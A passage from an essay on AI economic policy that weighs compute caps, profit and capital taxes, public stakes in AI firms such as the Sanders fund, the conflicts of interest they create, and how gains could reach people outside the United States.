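Under the AI Futures Project's *Plan A*, which Growiec and colleagues also discuss, countries would agree to limit the speed of AI development by capping how much computing hardware and how many robots companies can build. They would auction permits within the cap and pay the revenue to citizens as a dividend. This is one of the few proposals that address both who gains from AI and how safely it develops. It would also be one of the hardest to put in place, because it requires an international agreement and close monitoring.

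### When a tax on profits is enough

Jackson and Kanik (2026), in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, find that taxing only AI companies' profits can't compensate workers when AI first starts to replace them, even if one company has a monopoly.

An AI company's profit can be much smaller than the income workers lose because of its product. Suppose 1,000 translators earn $50,000 a year each. A company introduces an AI translator that initially replaces only ten of them. For each translator replaced, it charges $49,000 a year and spends $48,000 running the system, so its annual profit is $10,000. But employers now won't pay any translator more than $49,000, so translators as a group lose about $1 million a year. Taxing away the company's entire profit would cover about 1% of that loss.

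Years later, the AI costs $10,000 a year to run, the company charges $30,000, and customers use it to do the work of 5,000 people. The profit is now $100 million. If all 1,000 original translators earn $20,000 less than before, together they lose $20 million, and a 20% profit tax is enough to compensate them.

In Jackson and Kanik's model, other workers have to help cover a shortfall at the beginning. A tax can do this by drawing on the pay of people who build AI and can't be replaced by it, such as some engineers and researchers, whose wages grow faster than the economy. Amodei has similarly said that sharing the gains will involve "taxes on people like me".

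The tax rate depends on the government's goal. If it only wants displaced workers to consume as much as they did before AI, the rate on AI builders first rises and later falls, because the builders' wages eventually grow so much that a small percentage is enough. If it wants all workers to gain equally, the rate has to keep rising. The 11% and 44% taxes above differ in the same way.

If AI companies compete fiercely, there is no monopoly profit to tax. Jackson and Kanik don't consider this bad, because a monopolist slows the spread of AI and protects some wages but leaves less to share. They find that restoring competition always leaves AI builders better off after taxes, even though the builders pay for the transfers.

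The model is more useful for the years before AGI than for AGI itself. It assumes that AI companies will always need engineers whom AI can't replace, and that people will work just as much no matter how heavily the government taxes them. If AI takes over AI research too, the tax revenue from those engineers disappears, and the government has to tax capital instead.

### Companies could move or invest less

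The economist Phillip Magness told The Center Square that the Sanders tax could push technology companies abroad or make them less competitive if they stay. He also expects the tax to reduce the share prices on which the $7 trillion estimate depends. If prices fell by 30%, the fund would start with $4.9 trillion and pay about $720 a year instead of $1,030.

In principle, a one-time tax on existing shares doesn't discourage investment already made, but this one would also apply to any company that later passed $200 million in receipts. Suppose an investor puts $100 million into a start-up and expects the stake to be worth $180 million if the company succeeds. The tax would reduce the stake to $90 million, so the investor would lose $10 million. Investors would back only companies they expected to more than double in value, and some founders would move or try to stay below the threshold.

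Forced separation could also cut off capital. As Leddy describes the bill, an AI company's owners couldn't engage in other kinds of business. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) puts Amazon's stake in Anthropic at 14.6% and Google's at 13.4%. Both companies would apparently have to sell those stakes or move them into separate AI businesses, and Anthropic would lose two of its largest sources of money.

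Governments have some ways to stop companies avoiding a tax by moving. Growiec and colleagues cite a proposal to base each company's contribution on its sales in a country instead of on where it is headquartered. A developer that moved from San Francisco to Singapore would still owe money on its sales to Americans. Data centres are also hard to move once built and connected to power. Still, Growiec and colleagues think most capital taxes would work much better with international cooperation, because otherwise companies will look for tax havens.

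A 5% contribution from every developer is probably too small to make many of them leave. That risk is much more serious with a 50% transfer, and nobody has good evidence on how far investment would fall.

### Public owners might want profit more than caution

Axios pointed out that if the government owned part of OpenAI, it would have a financial interest when deciding whether to limit the release of the company's models. Washington had made such a decision days earlier, when it delayed GPT-5.6. Bruce Schneier, a security technologist at Harvard, told The Center Square that the Sanders plan is "absolutely nutty" because technology executives would keep control while regulators gained a conflict of interest.

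The conflict could also affect voters. If a safety rule lowered the value of AI companies by 10%, the Sanders fund would lose $700 billion, and each American's dividend would fall by about $100 a year. A family of four would lose about $400 a year but would not see the reduction in risk. Politicians who supported the rule would have to defend an obvious cost to every household.

Sanders would reply that the public needs voting shares so that it can slow AI down. This could work if the commission took safety seriously, since it would have half the votes and wouldn't need to wait for a new law. But the commission would also have to keep the fund solvent, and presidents would choose its members.

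Schneier would tax AI companies instead and use public money to build an AI model outside the market. Taxes don't entirely avoid the conflict, because the federal government already takes 21% of taxable corporate profits and so gains when AI companies do well. A dividend is probably more dangerous politically because each voter can see what it is worth.

A fund that owned a small part of the whole economy would have better incentives than one that owned only AI companies. A disaster that destroyed much of the economy would cause the broader fund heavy losses, however much its AI shares had already earned. Non-voting shares would also reduce officials' power to favour one developer over another, although they wouldn't remove the financial interest.

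### If competition leaves little profit to share

Pledges and AI funds pay out only if AI companies become valuable. If price competition keeps developers' profits near zero, users gain through lower prices, but a windfall clause pays nothing and a 5% stake in a developer is worth little. Pledges are therefore useful insurance against competition failing, because a developer's pledges are worth the most if it pulls far ahead and keeps its prices high.

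Stakes in AI developers don't insure workers against losing income to owners of other capital. In the country with an income of 300, AI developers might receive 30 in rent while everyone else's capital earns 240. A 5% stake that captured 5% of the rent would bring in 1.5, while workers lost 30 in wages. Even taking all the rent would only just replace those wages, and competition could reduce the rent to zero. An 11% tax on all capital income would raise about 30, and most of that revenue would remain if competition eliminated the rent.

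A fund meant to share the gains from AGI should therefore own stakes in more than just AI developers. The Sanders bill is better designed in this respect than OpenAI's offer because it also covers data centres, computing infrastructure and robotics.

### Most people don't live in the United States

Americans make up about 4% of the world's population. If the Sanders fund paid its $350 billion a year to everyone alive instead of only to Americans, each person would get about $42. The National's *Anthropic commits 5% stake to 'public benefit fund' amid growing AI backlash* (2026) reported that Elon Musk promised to give every American child a share in SpaceX next year, which would also exclude children in other countries.

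This is hard to reconcile with the usual argument for a public stake. Sanders says that AI companies owe the public a share because they built AI from humanity's collective knowledge. DeHaven objects that such a stake differs from the funds in Alaska and Norway, which came from resources those governments already owned or controlled. Sanders's argument is a reasonable answer, but it gives a writer in Nairobi as strong a claim as one in New York.

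Other governments could tax AI sales within their borders, but they would have trouble taxing profits that belong to foreigners. A sales tax might also make AI more expensive for the people it is meant to help. Growiec and colleagues note that when a country is behind the technological frontier, its people can end up more equal but poorer simply because foreign owners take the income.

Voluntary money can cross borders more easily. Equal payments to everyone would be a poor use of it, since much would go to people who don't need it. The World Bank estimates that roughly 800 million people live on less than $3 a day. Split among them, Anthropic's $70 billion would give each person about $88, or at least a month's income. But those people can't vote for Anthropic's board or sue the company if it changes its plans. The US Congress could compel a much larger transfer, but it isn't accountable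 to them either.
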